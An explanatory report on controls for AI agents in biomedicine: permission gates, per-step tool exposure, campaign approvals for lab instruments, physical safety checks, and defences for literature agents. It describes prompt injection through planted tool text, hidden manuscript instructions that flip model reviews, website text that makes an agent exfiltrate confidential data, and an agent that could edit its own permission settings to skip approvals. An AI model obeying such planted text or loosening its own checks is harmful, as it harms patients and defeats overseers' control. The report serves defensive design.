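A hospital's system may accept an order but fail to confirm it, and an agent that receives no confirmation may send the order again. Under *Agenra* (2026), each approval can be used only once, even if the call fails, so the second attempt needs a new one. Somebody then has to find out whether the first order arrived. This takes time, but a repeated drug order could give a patient a double dose.

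A digest doesn't prove who gave the approval, so the gate has to store approvals where the agent can't write to them, or require a digital signature. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) extends signatures to the facts behind a decision. To prescribe a controlled drug, its agent must collect signed statements from the health record, a drug interaction service and a register of prescribing licences. Each statement expires and is valid for only one request, so the agent can't reuse last week's interaction check for another patient.

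### Giving the agent fewer tools

The formula's first condition puts least privilege into practice. In the PhysicianBench tests, Liu and colleagues gave agents separate tools for reading and for creating entries in a health record. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) similarly defines separate actions for record tools, so that a policy can allow one kind of entry and block another. An agent that looks for overdue tests needs to read results, medicines and existing orders, and perhaps to create a laboratory order, but it doesn't need a tool that creates prescriptions.

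A list of permitted tools is a crude limit by itself. Of 33 attack variants that Aljumaily and colleagues tried, a tool list would have admitted 27. Simple checks on a tool call's arguments would have admitted 18, more careful checks would have admitted 6, and limits tied to the task would have admitted one. Some variants added a recipient to a permitted message, which a tool list can't detect.

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) applies tool lists to drug discovery. A supervising agent hands work to specialised ones. A research worker can search databases of proteins, compounds and clinical trials, but it can't start docking, a compute-intensive calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein, because the software leaves that tool off its list. A computation worker gets the docking tools. These limits apply in the strict mode, which is meant for production. A permissive mode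 for debugging shows every worker every tool, so an organisation would have to make sure that nobody leaves it on.

Mozi also pauses at set points, for example before it finalises a list of molecules to synthesise. A scientist can approve or reject the result, correct a setting or return to an earlier stage. In a demonstration on Parkinson's disease, an expert replaced the software's predicted binding site with one taken from a known molecule.

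Cao and colleagues evaluated the system on PharmaBench, a set of 88 drug discovery tasks. With the larger of two models, it answered 33 of 54 classification tasks correctly, against 20 for Biomni, another biomedical agent running on the same model. It also answered 6 of 26 multiple-choice questions correctly, against Biomni's 4. With the smaller model, the scores were 25 against 23 on classification and 2 against 1 on multiple choice. These scores measure scientific accuracy, not whether the tool lists stopped workers from using forbidden tools, which the researchers didn't test. The two systems also differ in many other ways, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the tool lists.

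A fixed list leaves an agent with the same tools throughout its job. Risk-aware causal gating, the method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, June 2026), recalculates the list at every step. It gives each tool a risk level and a set of facts that must be true before the agent may see it. The software plans a route from the current state to the goal and shows only the next tool on that route. If one of the facts required for a risky tool is missing, the software keeps the tool hidden and offers a step that can establish that fact, such as asking for confirmation. If no such step exists, it stops and calls for a person.

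For the warfarin patient, the agent would have only search tools while it read the results. It would get the ordering tool once it had found the test overdue and a doctor had approved the order.

The planner adds a penalty for risky tools to the length of each route. When the penalty was small, the planner kept choosing short routes through a risky tool that the gate then hid, and half of the tasks that needed such a tool failed. With a larger penalty, the agent completed all of those tasks.

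Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. They planted instructions in 240 trials and used a scripted agent that obeyed them whenever it could see the tool they called for. The last column below shows how often the agent could see a risky tool without authorisation, including during harmless tasks.

| Tools the agent can see | Planted instructions that succeeded | Unauthorised exposures per task |
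|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 76.16 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 5.51 |
| Tools whose inputs are available | 75% | 3.11 |
| Next tool on the route | 25% | 0.11 |
| Next tool on the route, if authorised | 0% | 0.00 |

With seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, as with the scripted agent, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials without the authorisation requirement and 0% with it. The benchmark's design largely explains this uniformity, because its designers built a risky shortcut into 25% of the tasks and no model can call a tool that the software withholds. A more informative result is that all seven models still finished the tasks that required a risky tool. When planted text could forge the authorising fact, attacks again succeeded in 25% of trials.

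The protection therefore depends on what counts as authorisation. In RiskGate, the agent establishes "deletion approved" for a file by reading the file. Iyer and Suresh Babu require this fact to come from verified data or an explicit user action, but a hospital should look closely at any approval that the agent can obtain by opening a document. The method also doesn't check the arguments of a tool call. Once the ordering tool is visible, the agent can still order a test for the wrong patient, so a gate has to examine the call as well.

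### Changes to the agent's own settings

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists build and run analyses on shared computers. One agent used it to analyse brain recordings from 24 people. The system has three approval levels. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user then makes. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before it submits an analysis or writes elsewhere in the user's home folder. At "autopilot", it would act without confirmation, but the developers have not yet moved any class of action to that level.

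The rule about the home folder protects the gate itself, because the agents' permission settings are stored in files there. The agent runs under the user's own account, so every job is traceable to a person and the agent has no more rights than that person. But the agent can also write to any file the user can, including its own settings. It could change "ask before submitting" to "allow" and then submit an analysis without a prompt, and the software would not flag the submission. Thareja and colleagues therefore require approval for every such edit. They also require approval for every submission, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

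In a hospital, the same reasoning applies to the tool list, the dose limits, the list of approvers, and the log settings. Keeping these files where the agent's account can't write would be safer still, because a busy user may approve a prompt without reading it. The evidence from Pegasus AI Studio is a set of case studies, mostly by its developers and their collaborators. They show approvals working during ordinary repairs and reruns, but nobody tried to make an agent loosen its own settings.

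### What a working gate can miss

A gate enforces its rules exactly, even when they are wrong. Sankar and colleagues proved that their software applies a policy correctly, but this didn't establish that the policy is right. A language model had helped draft the rules, and people corrected them by hand. In a second set of tests, with planted and malicious instructions, the agents had almost no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, the gate refused even to register patients, so a clinic would soon switch it off.

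The gate also can't account for facts it doesn't have. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can be enough, because some facts emerge only later. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to three patients' rooms. The plan fits the request and the policy, but one room turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, and the safety of the robot's movements can be checked only while it moves. Laboratory instruments need similar checks on their physical state.

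An agent can also cause harm through what it writes. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, some medical attacks were meant to make the agent give a false diagnosis or ignore an allergy. Several kinds still succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases with the gate in place, because the agent could do the damage in its answer without calling a tool. The gate also lets through a false sentence in a report that the agent is allowed to write.

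An action may go ahead even after a correct decision to hold it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that pause and cancel functions in agent software have not always held actions back.

The hardest cases are actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. An agent might order six blood tests for a premature baby, each needing an acceptably small sample, but together they could take more blood than the baby can spare. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that assigning a risk level to each tool does not capture this. A gate that records past orders can limit the total blood drawn per day, but only if somebody anticipated the combination. Asking a person about every order would not solve the problem either, because a doctor who sees the requests one at a time may approve them all, and frequent prompts tend to make people less careful.

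## How are agents limited when they run laboratory instruments?

A laboratory agent may request dozens of measurements overnight, so having a scientist approve each one soon becomes impractical. Some laboratories restrict what the agent can request. In others, a scientist approves limits for a whole series of experiments in advance, and software checks every request against them.

### A fixed form for every design

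In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported experiments aimed at lowering the cost per gram of making a green fluorescent protein. The language model GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues write in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, including 29,527 in six rounds of design on 480 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less than the best published figure of $698. Part of the gain came from Ginkgo's staff, who improved the bacterial extract and the DNA template midway through.

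GPT-5 designed each experiment by filling in a structured description of a 384-well plate, and did not control any instrument. Ordinary software then used Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, to check the plate's layout, the standards and controls, and the number of repeats of each mixture. It also checked that every reagent was available and within its permitted volume. Other software turned each accepted design into an instrument run, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. This limits the model quite strictly, because it can't request an action that the description has no field for. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed.

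People prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents and plates. They also did a lot of troubleshooting. On early plates, results for the same mixture varied by more than 40% between wells. Staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so the machines could dispense them accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Staff also bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, if a supplier sold them.

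The early variation came from the liquids and the machines, which a design check can't examine. The check also accepted two plates with flawed designs. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more than the intended 20 microlitres. The team added a rule against this. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in every well. The machines could make that plate, but it was useless as an experiment because no protein formed.

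Two flawed plates out of 480 is a low rate, but the count includes only fundamental flaws that somebody noticed after the run, and would leave out designs that were merely uninformative. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as principal investigator and scored the designs. Smith and colleagues could not establish that this helped, because some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs.

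From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had access to the validation code. This makes it easier for a model to produce acceptable designs, but a laboratory that gives a model this access should decide which designs to accept using a copy of the code that the model can't edit.

### One approval for a whole campaign

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent more freedom in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto. The agent chose which samples to measure, sent them to a real instrument and used the results to choose the next sample. The instrument, a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. The agent was searching for the best oxidant, a chemical that drives the reaction, for making a known dye compound. The experiment had no biological component, but biomedical laboratories use the same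 kind of instrument and could use the same controls.

The agent proposed the experiment and chemists reviewed it. People then prepared the plate by hand. Its 28 wells held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

Before the measurements began, the agent drafted limits for the whole series. A card in a shared online project room showed the researcher the objective, the permitted wells, the measuring method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections (each injection is one measurement of one sample). Once the researcher approved the card, the agent could submit any measurement within those limits without asking again.

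A separate switch, the execution toggle, determines whether the agent may act on its own in that project room. The researcher can turn it off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next state-changing action. An emergency stop overrides both the toggle and the campaign approval. Until a person releases it, the stop blocks new submissions and prevents new results from activating the agent, but it doesn't interrupt an injection that is already running. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so its performance in a live run is unknown.

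Each request for an injection goes through a chain of checks:

1. On the laboratory server, software checks the format of the request, the emergency stop, the toggle, the campaign's limits and the measuring method.
2. The records system confirms that the researcher has access to the project and that the sample exists. It then opens a measurement record before the request joins the queue.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument so that nobody else can use it at the same time. It also checks the list of approved methods, the length of the queue and the state of the instrument.
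4. Straight after submission, the software asks the instrument for its status, which reveals any run that failed to start.

The agent has no other route to the instrument. It also can't approve a campaign, delete records or change the history of its own tool calls.

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures, and organic chemists agreed. It identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant by a wide margin, and a separate analysis of the same measurements in the manufacturer's software gave the same result.

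The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A background program started a new turn whenever a result arrived. Each time, the agent reread the campaign's saved state instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so a software restart would not make it lose its place.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the checks refused or postponed 12 of them:

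| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on agent execution | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Only the first of these checks concerned the agent's authority. The agent tried to submit an injection, was refused, and posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review. The other checks prevented duplicates and conflicts over the instrument, which is useful but fairly ordinary for laboratory software.

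All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The checks therefore refused nothing during the long unattended period, and the agent never requested an unapproved method. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can measure samples overnight without a person approving each one, but much weaker evidence that the checks would stop an agent following a planted instruction, because nobody tried to make the agent break the limits.

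The possible damage was also small, because each injection normally used 0.2 microlitres and the agent never prepared a sample or started a reaction. Liu and colleagues next want to let the agent choose new conditions for an operator or a machine to prepare. A bad choice could then waste material or create a hazard.

### A limit that changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and had the limit raised from 20 injections to 30. Because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, the new limit was entered directly in the campaign's record, and nobody approved it on a card.

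The agent played no part in this, and it didn't need the extra allowance because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the software checked each request against the number in the record, so it would have accepted a 21st injection that the original approval did not cover.

In this case the researcher who had approved the first limit also wanted the second, so the missing step made little difference. It would matter more where different people approve the work and run it. If a safety officer approves 20 injections and an operator can edit the record, the operator can extend the agent's authority without the officer knowing, and all the automatic checks would still pass.

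An amendment form would fix the immediate problem, especially if it showed the old and new limits side by side. The laboratory could also tie the approval to a digest of the exact limits, as a permission gate can do for a single order. Changing a limit from 20 to 30 would then invalidate the approval.

The injection limit also affects whether the agent finds the best well. The Toronto team later replayed the stored measurements through a simulated instrument, which released the data for a well only when the agent chose it. They ran 23 campaigns with limits from 1 to 28 injections. The agent never found the best well with one or two injections. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four injections, and in every campaign with eight or more.

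The agent usually reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it was allowed 28 injections, enough to measure the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. This happened in a single campaign, so it may have been chance. But a generous limit may change how an agent searches, which is another reason for researchers to set the limit deliberately.

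### Asking before every change

The agent in the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software for coordinating laboratory equipment, follows a stricter rule. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) gave it more than 40 tools. Tools that only read information run automatically, but the user must explicitly approve each use of a tool that changes something, such as one that submits an experiment or operates a device.

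Whether this is much more restrictive than the Toronto arrangement depends on what counts as one action. In a demonstration, the user asked the agent to submit a colour-mixing campaign of 30 experiments. The agent submitted all 30 with one tool call, and an optimisation program then chose the settings for each experiment in turn. Approving that call in effect approved the whole campaign. If the agent had submitted the experiments one at a time, the same rule would have required 30 approvals.

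A hospital or laboratory comparing such systems therefore needs to know how much work a single approval can start. The Toronto card shows this by listing the wells and the maximum number of injections. An approval request showing only a tool's name would give the user far less information, even if the software displayed one before every change.

EOS also validates a protocol before running it, checking that the devices exist, that the steps are in a possible order and that settings such as volumes are within their ranges. It returns any errors to the agent, which corrects them and tries again. The agent produced a correct protocol the first time in 97% of 65 attempts at four colour-mixing tasks. One of the two failures left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing the colours.

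A harder test used a description of a real platform for purifying drug compounds by crystallisation. The platform's own program looked for settings that improved yield, purity and the removal of impurities. In its first attempt, the agent aimed only at yield and treated the shaking speed as adjustable, although the original program kept it fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the agent making assumptions instead of asking. When they gave it a tool for asking the scientist questions, it noticed that the request had not specified the objectives and asked about them.

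For this kind of mistake, a question to the scientist before the agent writes the protocol is probably more useful than an approval prompt afterwards. Answering the question is easier than noticing that two objectives are missing from a finished protocol with 15 steps.

All the EOS tests used simulated laboratories or descriptions of equipment, and none measured whether users caught errors when approving an action. The Toronto campaign ran on a real instrument, but with only one plate and one researcher's project. Neither result shows which arrangement is safer. Approving a whole campaign suits repeated measurements, where software can check each request against a short list of wells and methods. It suits open-ended work less well, because nobody can list in advance all the conditions the agent might propose.

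### Checks on live physical conditions

A limit of 20 injections stays the same throughout the day, but many physical limits depend on current conditions, such as what is already in a container or how hot it is. The system in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* therefore compares the plan with the recorded state of the laboratory before an experiment. It checks live conditions again as the equipment carries out the steps, because somebody may have used up a reagent since the first check.

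*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, expresses such limits mathematically. It describes the laboratory's current state by a list of values *x*, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of equipment and the amounts of material. The permitted operating region is the set of states that satisfy every limit:

> cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i

For example, if a reactor must stay at or below 80 °C and its temperature is T, the limit is written as T − 80 ≤ 0. At 85 °C the left side is 5, so the reactor is outside the permitted region.

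Checking the temperature alone may come too late, since a reactor at 79 °C could still be heating rapidly. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the state may approach a limit. Let h = 80 − T be the remaining margin. In its simplest form, the rule is:

> rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The constant γ determines how strictly the controller limits heating. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 5 °C per minute at 30 °C, because it is 50 degrees below the 80 °C limit. The maximum falls to 1 °C per minute at 70 °C and to zero at 80 °C. If the agent asks for 3 °C per minute at 70 °C, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule and heats at 1 °C per minute.

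This controller changes the request, which a permission gate does not do. That is sensible for heating, where a delay could be dangerous. But the equipment may then do something slightly different from what the agent requested or a scientist approved, so the laboratory should record both the original command and the changed one.

Under the proposed framework, larger steps would follow a sequence similar to a bank transaction. The software records the request, reserves the equipment and takes a snapshot of the current state. It then simulates the whole step, checks the predicted result against the limits, carries out the step and confirms that the outcome matches the prediction. In the framework's example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a dangerous rise in temperature, so the software rejects the plan, and the agent proposes adding it over 30 minutes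 instead.

*Safe-SDL* does not report a controlled trial. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the model of the equipment is accurate and the sensors report the true state. The paper describes an automated synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next reaction with the wrong material. A check on live state would have accepted that step because the recorded state was wrong.

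#### Tests on real equipment

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes software, built by researchers at Google, that simulates a liquid-handling robot's commands before the robot carries them out. The software keeps a running model of the robot's workspace, including the volume in each well, the remaining pipette tips and the position of every lid, and runs each block of commands on a copy of this model.

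In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The software rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then switched to seven tips. The command was properly written, and a check that ignored the trough's dimensions would have allowed it.

In another test, the simulation did not detect a pipetting problem. The agent diluted coloured dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration. The commands passed the simulation, but for three of the four dyes each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator reviewed video from the side of the plate and found that the pipette tips were too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, each step diluted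 the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

The simulation tracks volumes, positions and supplies, but it did not predict how dye would settle inside a well. Delley and colleagues used only dye and water in these tests. Living cells and sticky protein solutions would probably behave in more ways that the simulation does not predict.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, tested a gate on a robot arm that poured liquids and adjusted the acidity of a solution. The gate has three layers, and an action must pass all of them:

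- The first checks that the command is complete and correctly written.
- The second checks that the action fits the current stage of the experiment. It blocks the arm from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube, for example.
- The third checks that the action is physically possible and that the necessary measurement will work.

When the gate blocks an action, it reports which rule the action broke, and the agent plans again. After each experiment, the system stores lessons about what worked and what the gate blocked.

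The team asked three language models to bring a solution to pH 5. The gate blocked an average of six actions per run without stored lessons and 0.67 with them. Most of the difference came from one model, whose blocked actions fell from 15 to two. The team appears to have run each combination of model and method only once, so the results give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

Fewer blocked actions mean the agent made better proposals, but they don't show that the gate catches every dangerous action, because the count excludes any action the gate wrongly allowed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people still write the safety rules and the robot's basic skills, and that this may limit how well the system handles new kinds of failure.

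#### Written rules tested in simulation

Most laboratories have safety rules, but they are in manuals written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to convert such rules into checks that software can run. For a rule against mixing an acid with bleach, the model identifies the type of hazard, the substances, the actions to watch (such as pouring and mixing), the condition to test, the severity and the response. Before the robot pours anything, the software looks up what the destination container holds and blocks the action if the rule forbids mixing the two substances.

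The team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and reworded them to make 812 examples. They then tested the model on rules from a source they had left out of its training. It identified which actions a rule applied to fairly well, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included actions. It reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, though this somewhat understates its accuracy because the scoring can treat "temperature above 80" and "80 below temperature" as different answers.

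Unsafe events occurred at a rate of 23.8% when checks from the trained system supervised a simulated robot, compared with 39.5% when the checks came from the same model before training. This comparison doesn't measure how much safer the robot was than it would have been without any checks.

A separate test replayed 100 scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe. Here the comparison did include a configuration without the safety layer:

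| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Rules labelled by people | 54 | 4 |

Automatic translation by the trained model missed 13 more scenarios than the human labels did. The human labels also missed the remaining 16, because the software had no suitable type of check. For example, it couldn't track the heat that a reaction gives off. Better reading of the manual would not help with those scenarios, and somebody would have to program a new check.

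Yang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where the software has an exact record of what each container holds. In a real laboratory, that information would have to come from labels, sensors and records, any of which may be wrong. Because accuracy on exact conditions was low, a safety officer should also read each converted rule before a robot uses it. Reviewing 203 rules once is manageable, unlike approving every movement of the arm.

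### Whether to run the experiment at all

An agent could keep to its injection limit, use an approved method and avoid collisions, yet still run a hazardous experiment. Liu and colleagues state that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. They suggest that a separate chemical safety agent could assess the hazards before a researcher approves a campaign. *Safe-SDL* describes a similar precaution in ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals before planning a synthesis.

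It would be unwise to let the agent decide whether an experiment is safe. *Safe-SDL* cites tests in which language models frequently failed to recognise hazards in complex laboratory scenarios. A list of prohibited substances is more dependable for the substances on it, but it can't be used to judge whether an unfamiliar experiment with permitted substances is safe.

In biology, an institutional biosafety committee makes part of this decision. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long required such committees at institutions that receive its funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. The committee, which includes members from outside the institution, considers the organism, the planned genetic change, the containment and staff training. Under the NIH guidelines, some low-risk experiments are exempt, others need registration when they begin, and riskier ones need the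 committee's approval before they start.

The committee reviews a description of the work, but an agent that chooses its own next experiment can drift away from that description. A laboratory could reduce this risk by copying the committee's conditions into the campaign's limits, for example as a list of permitted organisms and genetic changes. If the agent proposed something outside the list, the software would stop and the researcher would have to return to the committee. A researcher should not be able to change the list alone in the project room, as happened with the injection limit in Toronto.

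Companies that make DNA to order provide another check before the material reaches the laboratory. In customer screening, the company verifies who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. In sequence screening, it compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff follow up on worrying matches. The two kinds of screening complement each other because a reputable customer can still order something outside its approved work, and the same sequence may be appropriate for one laboratory but not another.

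The obligation to screen DNA orders varies by country. In the United States, it has rested largely on guidance and on conditions of federal research funding. A 2024 White House framework directed federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. An executive order of May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace that framework. A laboratory therefore needs to confirm its funder's current requirements before it lets an agent order DNA. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

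Customer screening is less informative when an agent places orders through an institution's existing account. The supplier may have verified the institution years earlier, and it can't tell whether a scientist has looked at a particular order. The simplest safeguard is to let the agent prepare the order but require a named scientist to compare the sequence with the work the biosafety committee approved and then submit the order.

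The Ginkgo experiments didn't raise this problem because staff supplied the DNA, which encoded the same fluorescent protein in all six rounds, and GPT-5 varied only the mixture around it. An agent that designed new proteins would need new DNA in each round, and limits on plates and volumes wouldn't restrict what that DNA encoded.

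## What limits does an agent need when it searches literature and edits databases?

An agent with read-only access to the literature can still cause harm, even though it can't waste a sample or change a prescription. It sends queries to outside services, may read documents written to manipulate it, and may pass on a finding from a false or retracted paper. The harm spreads further if the agent can write to a shared database, because researchers and clinicians who never saw the search will rely on the entry.

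### What search queries reveal

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to look into a patient's unusual symptoms. The agent sends one web query about a rare gene variant, another about a drug reaction, and a third about a local clinic. None includes the patient's name, but the company that runs the search engine could combine them and perhaps work out who the patient is. A laboratory's unpublished drug target could leak in the same way.

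In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage with company documents. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to alternate between private files and the public web. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to infer facts contained in the private files. The table shows how often the second model recovered at least part of a private fact when the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

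| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Privacy training, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Telling the original agent not to reveal private information reduced leakage to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less. The documents came from only three fictional companies, and the snooping model saw every query in order, so we can't estimate from these figures how often a hospital's agent would expose a patient's private information.

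Removing names would probably work less well in medicine. The agent often needs the name of a gene or drug to find anything, and a rare variant can identify a patient by itself. Restricting where the queries can go is safer. A hospital could keep its own copy of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and let any agent that can open charts search only that copy. If the agent needs an outside service, a permission gate can limit it to approved ones. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends approved tools with controlled access and contracts that protect patient data.

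Some systems avoid the problem by running locally. *EviSearch* (2026) describes agents that extract results from clinical trial papers entirely offline, using open-weight models. But a local copy of the literature needs frequent updates, or the agent will miss recent retractions.

### Instructions hidden in papers

Prompt injection, where an agent treats text it reads as an instruction, can also come from a scientific paper. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models whether a journal should accept each of 180 manuscripts on critical care and cardiology. They then added instructions, invisible to a human reader, to give the opposite recommendation. The models changed their recommendation in 84.4% of 720 cases. When the prompt included a warning to disregard such text, they still changed their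 recommendation in 76.8% of cases.

Noticing the hidden text didn't reliably protect the models. After the warning, Claude Opus 4 detected it in 98.8% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 38.9%. The team didn't repeat the reviews without the hidden text, so ordinary variation between reviews may explain some of the changes. It can't explain most of them, since DeepSeek-V3 had initially accepted 177 of the 180 manuscripts and then reversed every recommendation. The tests ran in July and August 2025, and newer models may be more resistant.

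A manipulated review is harmful, but an agent with access to private files and the web can do more damage. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which hidden instructions on a website made an agent retrieve confidential company data and send it to the attacker.

Dividing the work between two agents limits the harm that instructions planted in a paper can do. A reading agent opens outside papers but has no patient data and no tool for changing a database. It returns a short form with the paper's identifier, the finding and the supporting passage. An editing agent, which can change the database, receives the form but never opens the paper. A planted instruction may still mislead the reading agent, but it has nothing confidential to send.

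Free text in the form can carry the attack, so most fields should accept only identifiers or fixed options. Ordinary software should copy the supporting passage into the database without showing it to the editing agent. Dividing the work doesn't stop the reading agent from returning a false finding, so somebody still has to check the evidence.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

Checking that a cited paper exists isn't enough, because a real paper may be irrelevant to the claim. Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, had two small Gemini models judge 100 biomedical claims and cite papers by their PubMed identifiers. When the models answered from memory, 327 of the 335 identifiers belonged to real papers, but a separate model rated only three of those papers as relevant. One identifier cited for a claim about the regulation of inflammation belonged to a paper on children's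 eyeglasses.

When the same models searched PubMed, about 67% of the papers they cited were relevant. Search therefore helps a great deal but still leaves many bad citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from agents working on open biomedical questions. The agents invented only 0.7% of the identifiers, but 15.9% of the real papers didn't support the claims attached to them.

Fabricated references have already appeared in journals. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier audit that flagged thousands of suspected cases in published papers, with identifiers that led to unrelated work. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

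An agent should supply the exact passage behind each claim, so that software can confirm the passage is in the paper and a person can judge whether it supports the claim. EviSearch accepts a value only after a separate verifier has found it on the cited page. If its extraction agents disagree about a value, a person decides.

### False evidence

A passage can fully support a claim and still be false. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the preprints, even though at least one preprint included a statement that the entire paper was made up.

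In a controlled test for *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered copies of real datasets and made them available to three research agents, but not to the public. Across 450 runs, the agents presented the false conclusion without caveat 49.6% of the time and flagged the manipulation 6% of the time. The topics included hiring discrimination and self-driving cars, but none were biomedical.

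The team then warned the agents about falsified data and had them audit each dataset before relying on it. The agents looked for papers that cited the dataset, evidence that other people used it, odd statistics and conflicts with related data. None of the 150 audited runs ended in an unqualified false conclusion, although the agents still used the falsified data in 40% of them. The most useful warning signs were conflicts with other datasets and simple statistical anomalies. A careful forger could avoid impossible values, so comparing the data with independent evidence is probably the more durable defence.

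### Checking for retractions

Journals sometimes retract, or withdraw, published papers, often because of serious errors or fraud. Language models rarely identify retracted papers as retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles. Depending on the model, they described 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted.

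Their training data may be part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that a large collection of scientific papers used for training contains 48% of the 18,553 retracted health and biology papers it searched for. For 79% of a sample of retracted papers from all fields, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Search tools don't reliably solve the problem of retracted articles either. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles. None of the three tools designed for research answered all five correctly for any article. One of them, SciSpace, included retracted work in its topic overviews without a warning in eight of 15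 cases.

Ordinary software can do much better by looking up the paper's identifier. The *Officially corrected errors* study found 397 of 400 randomly chosen retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and OpenAlex marked 392 of them as retracted. The gate should run this check just before an agent adds an entry and repeat it regularly for existing entries, because journals may retract a paper years after publishing it.

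*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well an AI system avoids retracted work:

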